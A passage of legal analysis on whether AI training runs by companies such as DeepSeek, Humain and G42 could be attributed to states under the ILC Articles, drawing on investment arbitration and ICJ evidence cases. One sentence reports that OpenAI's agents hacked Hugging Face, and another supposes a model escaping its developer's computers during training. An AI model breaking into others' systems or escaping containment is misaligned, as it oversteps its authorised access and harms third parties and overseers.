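The critics' main legal evidence is Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). In a rough English translation, it obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work as the law provides. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning, up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. China's National Security Law of 2015 contains similar duties, including, in China Justice Observer's translation, a duty to assist security, police and military bodies.

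Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations in the intelligence law "ill-defined and open-ended". In the law's defence, it also forbids the agencies to exceed their powers and gives companies a right to complain if they do, though using that right would probably be risky for a company.

For attribution, it matters little which reading is correct. A duty to assist requires nothing specific until an agency asks for something. The duty is in force when DeepSeek trains a model to sell to software companies, just as it is when DeepSeek rents an office, but it determines neither decision. Under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, a claimant would need to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled the specific conduct. The broad reading gives the agencies a larger power but does not show that they have used it. The United States also has compulsory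 powers over its AI companies under the Defense Production Act, and an unused power does not make those companies' training American state conduct either.

If an agency actually required DeepSeek to hand over a customer's chat records, however, the handover would be the state's conduct because DeepSeek would be following an instruction. The earlier training of the model would still be DeepSeek's own conduct. If the agency instead required DeepSeek to train a new model to sort intercepted phone calls, that training run would be attributable to China, and the attribution clause would exempt it. It is unclear whether "support" in the Chinese law covers building a new model, but a tribunal would not have to decide, because attribution under Article 8 depends on what the state told the company to do, whether or not domestic law allowed it.

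The duty to assist doesn't satisfy Article 5 of the ILC Articles, because it gives the company no public power over anyone else. Article 12 of the Chinese law is more relevant, since it allows intelligence agencies to entrust work to outside organisations. If an agency used it to give a company legal power to intercept messages, the company could be exercising governmental authority when it intercepted them. Its ordinary commercial training would still not be an exercise of that authority.

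Governments still have good reasons to worry about the intelligence law. In October 2026 the United States banned DeepSeek from federal agencies. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the grounds included servers in China and the potential for China to obtain sensitive data. A careful customer can reject a product because of what an intelligence agency might demand later, but attributing conduct to the state requires evidence that the agency demanded the conduct.

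### DeepSeek's state investors

DeepSeek took a large amount of state money in 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in its second funding round. According to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. State investors supplied 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round, and included the telephone operators China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

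The 27% is the state investors' share of the money raised, not of the company. DeepSeek was worth about 615.5 billion yuan after the round, according to press reports, so the new investors together bought roughly 17% of the company, and the state investors among them bought a little under 5%.

They also seem to have little say in how DeepSeek operates. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites company registration records, examined in November, that list 31 investors in a partnership holding shares in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 99% of the firm that manages this partnership. China Mobile's investment arm supplied 7.65% of the partnership's registered capital, but a partnership's manager normally makes its decisions. The investors may have more influence through private agreements, which a company registry would not necessarily show.

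To direct a training run through these shares, a ministry would first have to direct China Mobile, because a state-owned company's decisions are not automatically the state's. China Mobile would then have to impose the decision on a partnership that Liang controls. It would be easier for the ministry to instruct Liang directly. If he trained the model on the ministry's instructions, the run would be attributable to the state under Article 8, whether or not the state had invested.

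DeepSeek is also unlikely to meet the test of complete dependence. Tencent, a private internet company, put 10 billion yuan into each round. Across both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and state investors 19%. DeepSeek could probably have raised a very large sum without the state.

### Orders about chips, travel and releases

Chinese officials intervene in the AI industry, sometimes forcefully. The documented interventions in 2026 concerned what developers could buy, where their staff could go and what they could send abroad. None amounted to an order to train a particular model.

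The evidence on chips is fairly weak. In September, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), the industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to report their plans to buy a new Nvidia chip, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not verify the account. If it is accurate, the companies filed their reports on the ministry's instructions. But they had chosen what they wanted to buy, and a company with permission to buy a chip still decides what to train on it.

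*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported in December that all three companies planned to move part of their 2027 spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers, with Tencent considering moving as much as half. They were responding to American restrictions, including limits on renting Nvidia computing abroad, not to an order from Beijing. The same restrictions reportedly put Z.ai behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that its major releases might take more than a year instead of six months.

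American officials have affected Z.ai's training a good deal, but that doesn't mean the United States is directing it. The same reasoning should apply to China's government when it restricts or encourages chip purchases. Even an order to use only Chinese chips would control just one input to a training run. The order would be evidence of state control, but the company could still choose the model's data, design and purpose.

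The travel restrictions come closer to the wording of Article 8 because they apply to particular people. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, reports that Chinese agencies told some researchers, founders and executives, including staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before going abroad. By September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives. Separate, more general rules took effect on 15 September. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) explains that these rules allow officials to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control rules and may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

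If officials refuse an engineer in Hangzhou permission to attend a conference, her absence is the result of a state decision, but the model she works on that week is still her employer's project. ThePrint noted that China had long restricted executives at state firms in this way and that including private companies was unusual. The wider restrictions are good evidence that the government regards these engineers as a national asset, but it can protect them without directing their work. A claimant would have much better evidence of control if officials also assigned the engineers to projects.

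Releases are more complicated because officials used both private meetings and public rules. In the summer the commerce ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including some unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described the outcome of these talks as still open. A discussion of possible limits isn't an instruction, even if it gives the companies a fair idea of what the ministry wants.

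In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, which let outside software use a model running on the developer's computers (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster wrote that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release their models openly and license them abroad (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)).

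This is regulation, much like an export licence anywhere else. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classifies as "core data", so a developer that wanted foreign customers might leave such data out of training, but that would be a commercial response to a general rule. If the ministry ordered Z.ai to keep one named model inside China, Z.ai's decision to withhold it would probably be attributable to China, as Anthropic's suspension of a model probably was to the United States.

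China's state planning agency issued the year's most forceful order in April, when it told the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. The order concerned ownership and did not make Manus's development work any more the state's conduct than it had been.

China's cyberspace regulator was also investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). The news came about two weeks after American agencies accused both companies of copying American models. The investigation suggests some distance between the regulator and the companies, but one part of a government may investigate what another part has encouraged.

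### When the state owns the company

The Chinese state controls China Telecom, which appears among DeepSeek's investors and trains its own models, called TeleChat. Suppose China Telecom's managers train a model to answer customers' questions about their phone bills because they expect it to save money. Suppose also that the Chinese army orders DeepSeek to train a translation model of a specified size, and DeepSeek does so.

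The attribution clause would exempt DeepSeek's training run but not China Telecom's, because the ILC Articles attribute conduct to a state and, in this example, the state ordered only DeepSeek's run. Most people would expect the reverse from the phrase "state-owner exemption." China Telecom's run would become attributable if a ministry used its control of the company to require that particular model. A general policy that state companies should invest more in AI would not be enough, because the managers would still choose what to train.

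Saudi Arabia's Humain is a harder case. Wamda's *PIF, Aramco join forces through HUMAIN to accelerate Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions* (2025) reports that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 and owns it. Humain develops AI models, data centres and cloud computing. An entry in the OECD's AI policy database, *HumAIn* (2026), calls it "Saudi Arabia's national AI company" and notes that PIF has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including Humain.

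A policy database's description of Humain as a "national AI company" does not make it a state organ under Saudi law or show that it has any governmental authority. Humain serves a national strategy, but private companies also build data centres and train models. So if Humain's managers decide to train an Arabic chatbot for banks, the training is by default Humain's own conduct, even though the state owns the company.

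Humain is nevertheless a much better candidate for complete dependence than DeepSeek. The state fund created and owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, was its chairman at the launch. A head of government who chairs a company can give it orders without a shareholder vote. Still, the public facts show Humain's reliance on the state more clearly than they show who makes its daily decisions. A chairman who chooses each model and moves engineers between projects may be running a branch of the state, but approving an annual budget is a normal part of the job. There is too little public evidence to tell which kind of control Humain is under.

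In October 2025 PIF and the Saudi oil company Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet for Aramco to buy a minority stake in Humain (The National, *Aramco to take minority stake in Saudi AI startup Humain*, 2025). Aramco's stake would be only weak evidence against Humain's complete dependence on the Saudi state, since the state controls Aramco too.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a more independent investor in Microsoft, which put $1.5 billion into it in 2024. At the time, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's stake makes complete dependence less likely, but the chairman's two jobs make Article 8 harder to apply. If he told G42 to train a model for the country's intelligence services, he would probably be giving a state instruction, whichever title he used. If he approved a product for hospitals, he would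 probably be acting as company chairman. If both hospitals and the intelligence services wanted a model, a tribunal would need to know why he had approved it, and G42 might have no record of his reasons.

### Public research institutes

A developer's connection to the state matters most when the developer is a public institute, because all the official work of a state organ is state conduct. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to a research council that the emirate's government set up. If the institute is an organ, even of a single emirate, the clause would exempt every Falcon training run, including runs for models that anyone can download. If the institute has its own legal personality and chooses its own research, those runs might not be exempt.

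The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence raise the same problem. Both train models and have had support from their city governments. The decision on Ukraine's Taras Shevchenko University suggests that such support isn't enough to make them state organs. The documents that created each institute would show its formal status, and records of who approves its projects, appoints its staff and decides on releases would show whether it operates that way in practice. Without these documents and records, we can't say with confidence whether the clause would exempt everything the institutes train or only the models that officials order.

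## Can tests made to assign responsibility decide who is exempt?

The International Law Commission wrote its attribution rules to determine which state must answer for a wrongful act, and its commentary says they are not meant for other purposes. A government that disliked the treaty's attribution clause could therefore object that using the rules to exempt AI developers misuses them.

The commentary's example is the power to make treaties. A foreign minister can commit a state to a treaty without producing written authority. A customs officer has no such power, but if the officer unlawfully seizes a foreign ship, the seizure is still an act of the state. International law therefore uses different tests for who acts for a state, depending on the purpose.

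The purpose of the attribution rules has also shaped their content. Article 7 protects victims by stopping a government from blaming a disobedient official, but an exemption has no victim to protect. The rules on private companies suit an exemption better because they are narrow and so leave most private development inside the treaty.

As a matter of law, the objection has a simple answer. States can adopt any test by agreement, and the Commission's description of its own purpose doesn't bind them. A practical worry remains, because a test can be lawful to borrow and still work badly in its new setting. The best evidence on this comes from investment arbitration, where tribunals have used a similar test to decide whether a state-owned company counts as private. (Trade rulings on "public bodies" have drawn on the ILC Articles too.)

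### The Broches test

ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, hears disputes between a state and a foreign investor, but not between two states. If a state-owned company sues a foreign government there, that government can object that the real claimant is another state. In 1972 Aron Broches, ICSID's first secretary-general, proposed a test under which a state-owned company could sue like any other investor unless it was acting as its government's agent or "discharging an essentially governmental function".

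The leading application is ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* (1999), in *CSOB v. Slovakia*. CSOB, a bank that had financed Czechoslovakia's foreign trade under communism, was left with many bad loans. After Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the bank agreed to transfer some of them to two collection companies, one set up by each new state, and lent the companies the money to pay for them. CSOB later claimed that Slovakia had broken a promise to cover the Slovak company's losses. Slovakia replied that the dispute was really between two states, because the Czech Republic owned more than 65% of the bank.

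The tribunal let the case proceed, holding that state ownership and control were not enough to disqualify the bank. It judged the bank's activities by their nature rather than their purpose. CSOB had long promoted government policy, but it had done so through ordinary banking transactions. A private bank might also remove bad loans from its books to attract private capital. Both governments had wanted CSOB to survive and had probably given it better terms as a result, but the tribunal did not think this turned a commercial deal into a governmental act.

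*Beijing Urban Construction v. Yemen*, decided in 2017, is closer to the case of a Chinese AI developer. The claimant, a construction company wholly owned by the Chinese state, had won a contract worth about $115 million to build a terminal at Sana'a airport. It alleged that in 2009 Yemeni forces had assaulted and detained its employees and kept them off the site. Yemen argued that the company was an agent of the Chinese government, citing official supervision of its assets and the role of Communist Party committees in state-owned companies.

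The tribunal found Yemen's account of the company's place in China's state-controlled economy "convincing but largely irrelevant". The company had won an open tender on commercial merit, and Yemen said it had ended the contract for poor performance, not for anything the Chinese government had done. There was no evidence that the company was acting for China when it built this terminal. The same reasoning would apply to evidence about party committees at a Chinese AI company.

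The tribunal described the Broches factors as the "mirror image" of the attribution rules in Articles 5 and 8. This makes its decision the best precedent for the attribution clause. Tribunals have used a test with much the same content to decide who may use a legal procedure, without asking whether any state had done wrong.

The precedent has flaws. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and State Owned Enterprises as Claimants* explains that a company that meets either half of the Broches test cannot sue at ICSID, which leaves state-owned investors unsure whether they will have access. The CSOB tribunal accepted that the bank had acted on the state's behalf for much of its existence. Critics think this should have ended the case, but the tribunal reasoned that even if CSOB had made the old loans as the state's agent, it was acting commercially when it later cleared them from its books.

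A more serious difference is the harm a mistake could do. A tribunal that misapplies the Broches test may deny one company access to one forum or make a government defend a claim it should not have faced, but a treaty body that misapplied the attribution clause could let a developer train a dangerous model without any of the treaty's limits.

### Classifying a training run in advance

An exemption is much more useful if people can apply it before the work begins. A developer needs to know whether the treaty limits the model it is planning, and inspectors need to know whether they may visit its data centre. People can often apply Article 4 in advance because it depends on whether the developer is a state organ, but Articles 5 and 8 depend on particular conduct, which may not have happened yet.

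Investment tribunals have disagreed about whether to judge companies by their status or their conduct. Hu (2020), in *State Enterprises in International Investment Disputes*, calls the two approaches "actor-focused" and "action-focused". An actor-focused tribunal mainly asks who owns the company and what purpose it serves. Hu associates this approach with the test for jurisdiction in the Maffezini case, which concerned a Spanish regional development company. An action-focused tribunal, such as the one in CSOB, asks what the company did in the events under dispute. Hu thinks this difference in approach explains why tribunals have reached conflicting decisions about state enterprises.

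Hu prefers the action-focused approach, arguing that the ILC Articles support it better and that it leads to more consistent decisions. State-controlled companies can be almost indistinguishable from private ones in practice, so ownership is a poor guide to what a company is doing. This argument is persuasive for arbitration, where a tribunal judges past events. But the decision on whether Beijing Urban Construction could sue came almost eight years after the company lost access to the airport site. If a treaty body took that long to classify a training run, the model would probably be obsolete by the time it ruled.

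Drafters could deal with part of this problem by exempting training runs instead of developers, and by requiring the government to tell the other parties before a run begins that it considers the run its own, and why. This could work well when the government bases its claim on instructions to the developer, because a written order can exist before training starts.

Control is harder to establish in advance. Before a run begins, a ministry can show only that it plans to control the work. Suppose its scientists supervise the first month and then leave the company's engineers to make all the important decisions. The ministry no longer has effective control, so the rest of the run should fall under the treaty. By then the model may already exceed the permitted size. The treaty would need a rule for runs that lose their exemption, perhaps requiring the developer to stop until the parties settle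 the matter.

The attribution rules in the ILC Articles classify conduct, but a model is an object that may change hands several times. A company might train a general-purpose model on its own initiative, retrain it for the air force on a ministry's orders, and later build a commercial product from the retrained version. Only the retraining would be the state's conduct. If the treaty limits training runs, drafters can apply the attribution clause to each run separately. If it also limits who may possess certain models, they will need another rule to decide whether this model is exempt.

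### Governments that want attribution

Hu observes that when an investor has a dispute with a state-owned company, the state usually argues that the dispute is between two businesses. Under the attribution clause, a government that wanted its developer exempt would have to argue instead that the developer's conduct was the state's own.

Its rivals would have to change their arguments too. Yemen had good reason to call Beijing Urban Construction an agent of China, because the argument could have ended the case. Under the attribution clause, the same claim would help the company. If an American official called DeepSeek an arm of the Chinese state, the official would be arguing for DeepSeek's models to be exempt from limits that bound American companies, and China would only have to agree.

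This might make governments more careful about accusing other states of acting through companies, which would not be a bad result. But governments sometimes need to make such accusations, for example after a cyberattack. Because Article 8 applies to specific conduct, the accuser could argue that the company attacked on an intelligence agency's orders but trained its models on its own initiative. The accusation would support a general exemption only if the accuser went much further and alleged that the company was completely dependent on the state.

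A bigger danger is that nobody would challenge a doubtful claim to exemption. Two governments with large AI programmes would be best placed to object, but if both wanted exemptions, each might accept the other's claims so that its own went unquestioned. In an ordinary dispute over responsibility, by contrast, the injured state has a strong reason to test the other side's account.

The exemption could then become very large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that major AI projects will be "state-involved efforts" and that the main threat to an agreement will come from well-resourced states. State involvement alone does not establish attribution, but a government that already funds and supervises a project could easily instruct it to train a particular model. If the assumption is correct, the attribution clause might exempt most of the development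 the treaty was meant to limit, including projects backed by the states best able to evade inspection.

Other parties to an AI treaty might be able to challenge a convenient arrangement between two AI powers. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that all parties to the climate treaties have a legal interest in the main obligations to reduce emissions. A party can therefore demand that another stop a breach, even if it has suffered no injury itself. An AI treaty might give third countries a similar right if it also protected a common interest.

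### The price of claiming a training run

Governments might also hesitate to claim a training run because they could become responsible for its consequences. If a government truthfully says that it directed the run, the run is already its conduct under Article 8. If it exaggerates its role, it could still be responsible under Article 11, which covers conduct that a state adopts as its own.

The main example is the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran in November 1979, when militants took its staff hostage. The ICJ did not treat the initial attack as an act of Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue and that the hostages would remain there to put pressure on the United States. Other Iranian authorities endorsed and followed this policy. The Court held that their decision to continue the occupation turned it into an act of the Iranian state.

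Under the commentary, a state adopts a company's conduct only if it goes beyond approval and identifies the conduct as its own, clearly and unequivocally, in words or by its behaviour. Praise would not normally be enough. For example, if a minister congratulates a company on a new model, the state has not adopted the training. A state can, however, adopt conduct that it opposed and regrets, if it makes clear that it accepts responsibility.

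Adoption can also settle a case when the evidence of state direction is uncertain. The commentary discusses the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, whom a group of Israelis captured in Buenos Aires in 1960. Argentina accused Israel of complicity. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, neither admitted nor denied it, and called the captors a "volunteer group". The capture was Israel's conduct under Article 8 if Israel had instructed the group. If nobody could prove that, Israel's later adoption of the capture might still have made it Israel's conduct.

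A formal notice that a training run is attributable to a government looks very much like an acknowledgement and adoption of the run. The government would find it hard to argue that it was only invoking an exemption and had not accepted responsibility, because the attribution clause refers to rules that deal only with responsibility. It could add an express disclaimer of responsibility to its notice, but the other parties could then fairly ask why it should receive the exemption.

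Adoption might also cover the run from its beginning. According to the commentary, there is good reason to give a clear and unqualified adoption retroactive effect, as a tribunal did in a dispute over lighthouses. Crete began breaching a concession agreement while it was an autonomous territory of the Ottoman Empire. The tribunal held Greece liable partly because it endorsed and continued the breach after taking over Crete.

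Even so, claiming the exemption would carry less legal risk for a government than it first appears to. A state can adopt some of a company's conduct without adopting the rest. Claiming a training run would not automatically mean claiming the model's later release or an attack using it. The claim would also remove the run from the treaty, so an injured country could not rely on the treaty's limits on training and would have to show that the state had broken some other obligation.

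To obtain compensation, the injured country would also have to prove that the breach caused its loss. The ICJ confirmed in its climate opinion that this requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". Suppose a model escapes from its developer's computers during training and damages a foreign electricity network. The training is directly connected to the damage, so a government that had claimed the training run as its own could face a serious claim for compensation. The connection is much weaker if a criminal group buys access to the finished model two years later and uses it to attack a hospital.

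The prospect of responsibility would therefore deter governments mainly from claiming runs they thought might cause harm during training. It would be a weaker deterrent when a model's dangers come from later use. Drafters could strengthen it by granting the exemption only to a government that promised to compensate other countries for harm the model caused, however it happened. This would go beyond Article 11, since the commentary treats a promise to pay for someone else's wrongdoing as a separate agreement. A government that considered a model vital to its defence might still accept the condition.

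### Responsibility without attribution

Even if a training run is a company's own conduct, the state may still be responsible for failing to control the risk. In the Tehran case, the ICJ also held Iran responsible for the period before it adopted the occupation. The militants were acting privately at that stage, but Iran breached its own duty of due diligence because it knew of the danger to the embassy, had the means to protect it and failed to act.

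*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains how the duty of due diligence works. In the best-known statement of the duty, the ICJ held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The duty applies only if the state knows about the potential harm and could prevent or reduce it through reasonable action. The presence of a danger on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew about it.

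In 2021 a UN group of government experts discussed what a state would need to know before it had to respond to malicious cyber activity. The group referred to a state that is aware of the activity or has been notified of it in good faith, and did not require states to monitor everything on their networks. States still disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace or only a voluntary norm. But the approach would suit AI quite well, because a country worried about a foreign company's model could notify the company's government of the danger without having to prove that the government controlled the company.

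Due diligence requires a state only to make a proper effort, so a state that takes all appropriate measures has not broken the duty even if harm occurs. Attribution can therefore still help a victim. If a company's cyberattack counts as the state's own act, the state cannot excuse itself by showing that it regulated the company carefully.

### Regulating private conduct in the climate opinion

The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion explains most clearly why a duty to regulate does not depend on attribution. Some participants had argued that states were not responsible for private companies' greenhouse gas emissions because the companies' conduct was not attributable to them. The Court replied that the wrongful act was the state's failure to meet its own obligations, including its duty to regulate private companies with due diligence, and not the emissions themselves, so there was no need to attribute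 the companies' conduct to the state.

The Court added that a state might fail in its duty through its treatment of fossil fuel production, including by granting exploration licences or subsidies. Under Article 8, a government's payment for a private laboratory's computing does not make the training attributable to the state. But the payment is the government's own act. By the same reasoning, if the government knew that the laboratory had poor safeguards when it paid, the payment could be evidence that it had failed to take reasonable care.

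The comparison with climate change has limits. The opinion is not binding, and it relied on a large body of treaties and on science that can measure each country's contribution to global emissions. There is much less international law on AI, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. The reasoning about private companies should apply to AI, but the obligation to regulate them needs its own legal basis.

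### A duty to regulate AI developers

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely this is. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against a serious and irreversible danger.

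They distinguish two duties that states have under human rights law. A state must not take life arbitrarily, so it has a direct obligation to respect the right to life when its own bodies design AI systems. It must also protect people from threats to their lives, whether a public or a private body designs the system. Private companies have no direct obligation under human rights law, so the state has to impose one through its domestic law. Attribution affects which duty is more relevant, but the state has a duty in either case.

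Druzin and colleagues look at cases about natural disasters and dangerous industrial activities to work out what protection would involve. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, set up, run, secured and supervised. For AI, this might mean a licence for large training runs and inspectors who could check a developer's safeguards. If the danger crossed a border, the state where the developer worked could be responsible for failing to prevent it.

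Uncertainty about the risk makes the argument difficult. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to life. Extinction by a future AI system would be hard to fit into that test. Druzin and colleagues prefer the UN Human Rights Committee's broader test, which asks whether a threat is reasonably foreseeable. In a case brought against Australia by Daniel Billy and others, the Committee considered threats from rising seas that were still 10 to 15 years away.

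That approach supports early action, but scientists understood the threat of rising seas well. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence, and that lawyers disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle means. They also discuss a weaker reading, under which a state may regulate an uncertain risk but does not have to. Their case for a binding duty to prevent extinction is therefore plausible but not settled.

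The case is stronger for dangers that have already appeared. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a government could hardly claim that it did not know AI agents could break into other people's systems. It should therefore require safeguards against a similar attack on a foreign hospital, even if it doubts that AI could cause human extinction.

Some duties concerning military AI also apply regardless of who built the system. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, which do not include the United States, to check whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they develop or buy. An army therefore can't avoid the check by ordering a targeting system from a private company, and the secrecy of the company's methods doesn't excuse the army from asking how the system works. The purchase is the state's own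 conduct, even if the company's earlier training of the model was not.

A government could also regulate the companies that supply computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, the abstract of a conference paper on covert uses of AI below the level of armed force, proposes that states carry out their due diligence partly through cloud companies. A state could require them to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk work and sometimes suspend access. The duty of due diligence under international law belongs to the state, and the abstract does not claim that cloud companies have a general duty of their own. The state could impose the same checks on state-owned and private customers.

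Lawyers still disagree about whether due diligence is a general principle, an obligation in its own right, or a standard of care that belongs to other obligations. The International Law Commission has begun to study the question, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, produced a first report in 2026. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal, 2026), by a member of the Commission, calls due diligence "one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law". The negotiators of an AI treaty would not have to wait for the Commission, because they could write the duty and the measures it requires into the treaty.

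Take again the ministry that pays for 60% of the computing for a private company's training run and approves its safety plan, and suppose that the run far exceeds the treaty's size limit. Under the attribution clause, the parties would have to settle whether the ministry controlled the run before they could tell whether the treaty applied. If the treaty instead obliged each party to take reasonable steps against oversized runs on its territory, the government would be in breach because it knew about the run and did nothing to stop it, even if the company had made every decision about the training.

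## Who would have to prove control, and with what evidence?

A government may claim that its ministry ordered a training run, and a rival may doubt that the order existed. The ILC Articles do not settle which of them has to prove its case. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, quotes the Commission's commentary that the Articles do not deal with "issues of evidence or the burden of proof". If the treaty's attribution clause did not address proof either, the tribunal hearing the dispute would probably follow the practice of the International Court of Justice.

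At the ICJ, a party that asserts a fact must normally prove it, and the standard of proof depends on the accusation. In the Srebrenica case, Bosnia argued that it only had to show its claims were more likely true than not, while Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and it applied the same standard to whether the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required "a high level of certainty".

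In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that standards like these were designed to keep findings of genocide rare. Six months later the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, by nine votes to six according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. The standard can therefore be met, but Myanmar's army is a state organ, so the case offers little guidance on how to prove that a state controlled a private company.

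A party claiming an exemption accuses no one of wrongdoing, so a tribunal would have no obvious reason to demand fully conclusive evidence. An allegation that a government had forged its orders to a company would be much graver and might require stronger evidence. Drafters who want a particular standard of proof should write it into the treaty.

### When the other state has the evidence

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel the British navy had swept and thought safe. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its witness, Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ (1949) found this evidence insufficient because he had not seen anyone lay the mines and other parts of his account were second-hand.

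Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The Court refused to presume this from Albania's control over its own waters and did not shift the burden of proof. But a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state's territory, so the Court allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

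The inferences in this case were strong. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. When Britain swept the channel in November, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, and never opened an investigation. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić dissented because he thought the majority was relying on conjecture, partly because a new and inexperienced government might behave oddly for other reasons.

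A country that doubted another's claim to have directed a training run would also struggle to get evidence, because the contracts and emails would be abroad. It might still point out that the company had advertised the model to banks before the supposed order, or that the ministry never took delivery.

The ICJ has been fairly tolerant of official secrecy. In *Corfu Channel*, it asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its warships had been sent to spy on Albania's coastal defences. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal that the events did not support. In the Srebrenica case, Serbia produced defence council records with passages blacked out as military secrets. Bosnia asked for the full text and argued that Serbia should have to disprove attribution. The Court did not order full copies or reverse the burden. It said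 Bosnia had plenty of other material, but also noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions.

A state risks more by destroying evidence if it has a duty to preserve it. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, reports that the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had breached a 2020 order to preserve evidence. An AI treaty could impose a similar duty on any government that claims the exemption, so that a missing approval log would itself be a breach.

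### What persuaded the Court, and what did not

The United States did not appear when the ICJ considered the merits of *Nicaragua v United States of America*, so the evidence listed at the head of the judgment includes press reports, statements by government representatives, witness testimony and implicit admissions. This was enough to attribute to the United States the attacks on oil installations that its agents had directed, even though, as a summary published by Kentucky YMCA (2022) explains, nobody proved that American military personnel took a direct part. The Court did not attribute the contras' crimes to the United States, because the evidence did not connect American officials with the particular operations.

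A claim about a training run would therefore need evidence connecting officials with that run, but not proof that civil servants had operated the computers.

Congo had much less success in *Armed Activities*, its case against Uganda. It claimed that from September 1998 Uganda had created and controlled the MLC, a rebel group led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. Uganda admitted giving the group "just enough" military support for its own purposes. Congo relied on a book by Bemba and on a disengagement plan that treated the MLC and the Ugandan army as one unit. The ICJ (2005) found that the cited pages of the book covered a later period, March to July 1999, and did not show that Uganda had created the group. The plan only identified where forces were. Bemba had also insisted in November 1999 that he, not Uganda, was in control.

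The Court set aside a Human Rights Watch report, magazine articles, part of a UN report that relied on second-hand accounts, and the statement of a deserter who was helping Congo to prepare its case. Its reasons, given for the whole group, were that the items were uncorroborated, second-hand, sometimes partisan, or did not contain what Congo claimed. It concluded that it had no probative evidence that Uganda "controlled, or could control" how Bemba used the support, and it found that none of Articles 4, 5 and 8 was satisfied. It did not have to choose a test of control, because the evidence would not have met any test. Uganda's training and military support were still unlawful as Uganda's own acts.

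One document did help Congo on a different question, whether Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri. In a letter of 18 June 1999, a Ugandan general appointed a provisional governor for a new province that included Ituri. Uganda replied that the general had acted against orders and that his superiors had disciplined him. The Court still treated his conduct as clear evidence of Ugandan authority. A dated letter from the general who made the appointment was stronger evidence than extensive commentary by outsiders.

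Press reports about dealings between governments and AI companies, such as the anonymous accounts of the NSA's request to pause cryptography research, would be similarly weak evidence without corroboration.

### Proof when a government wants attribution

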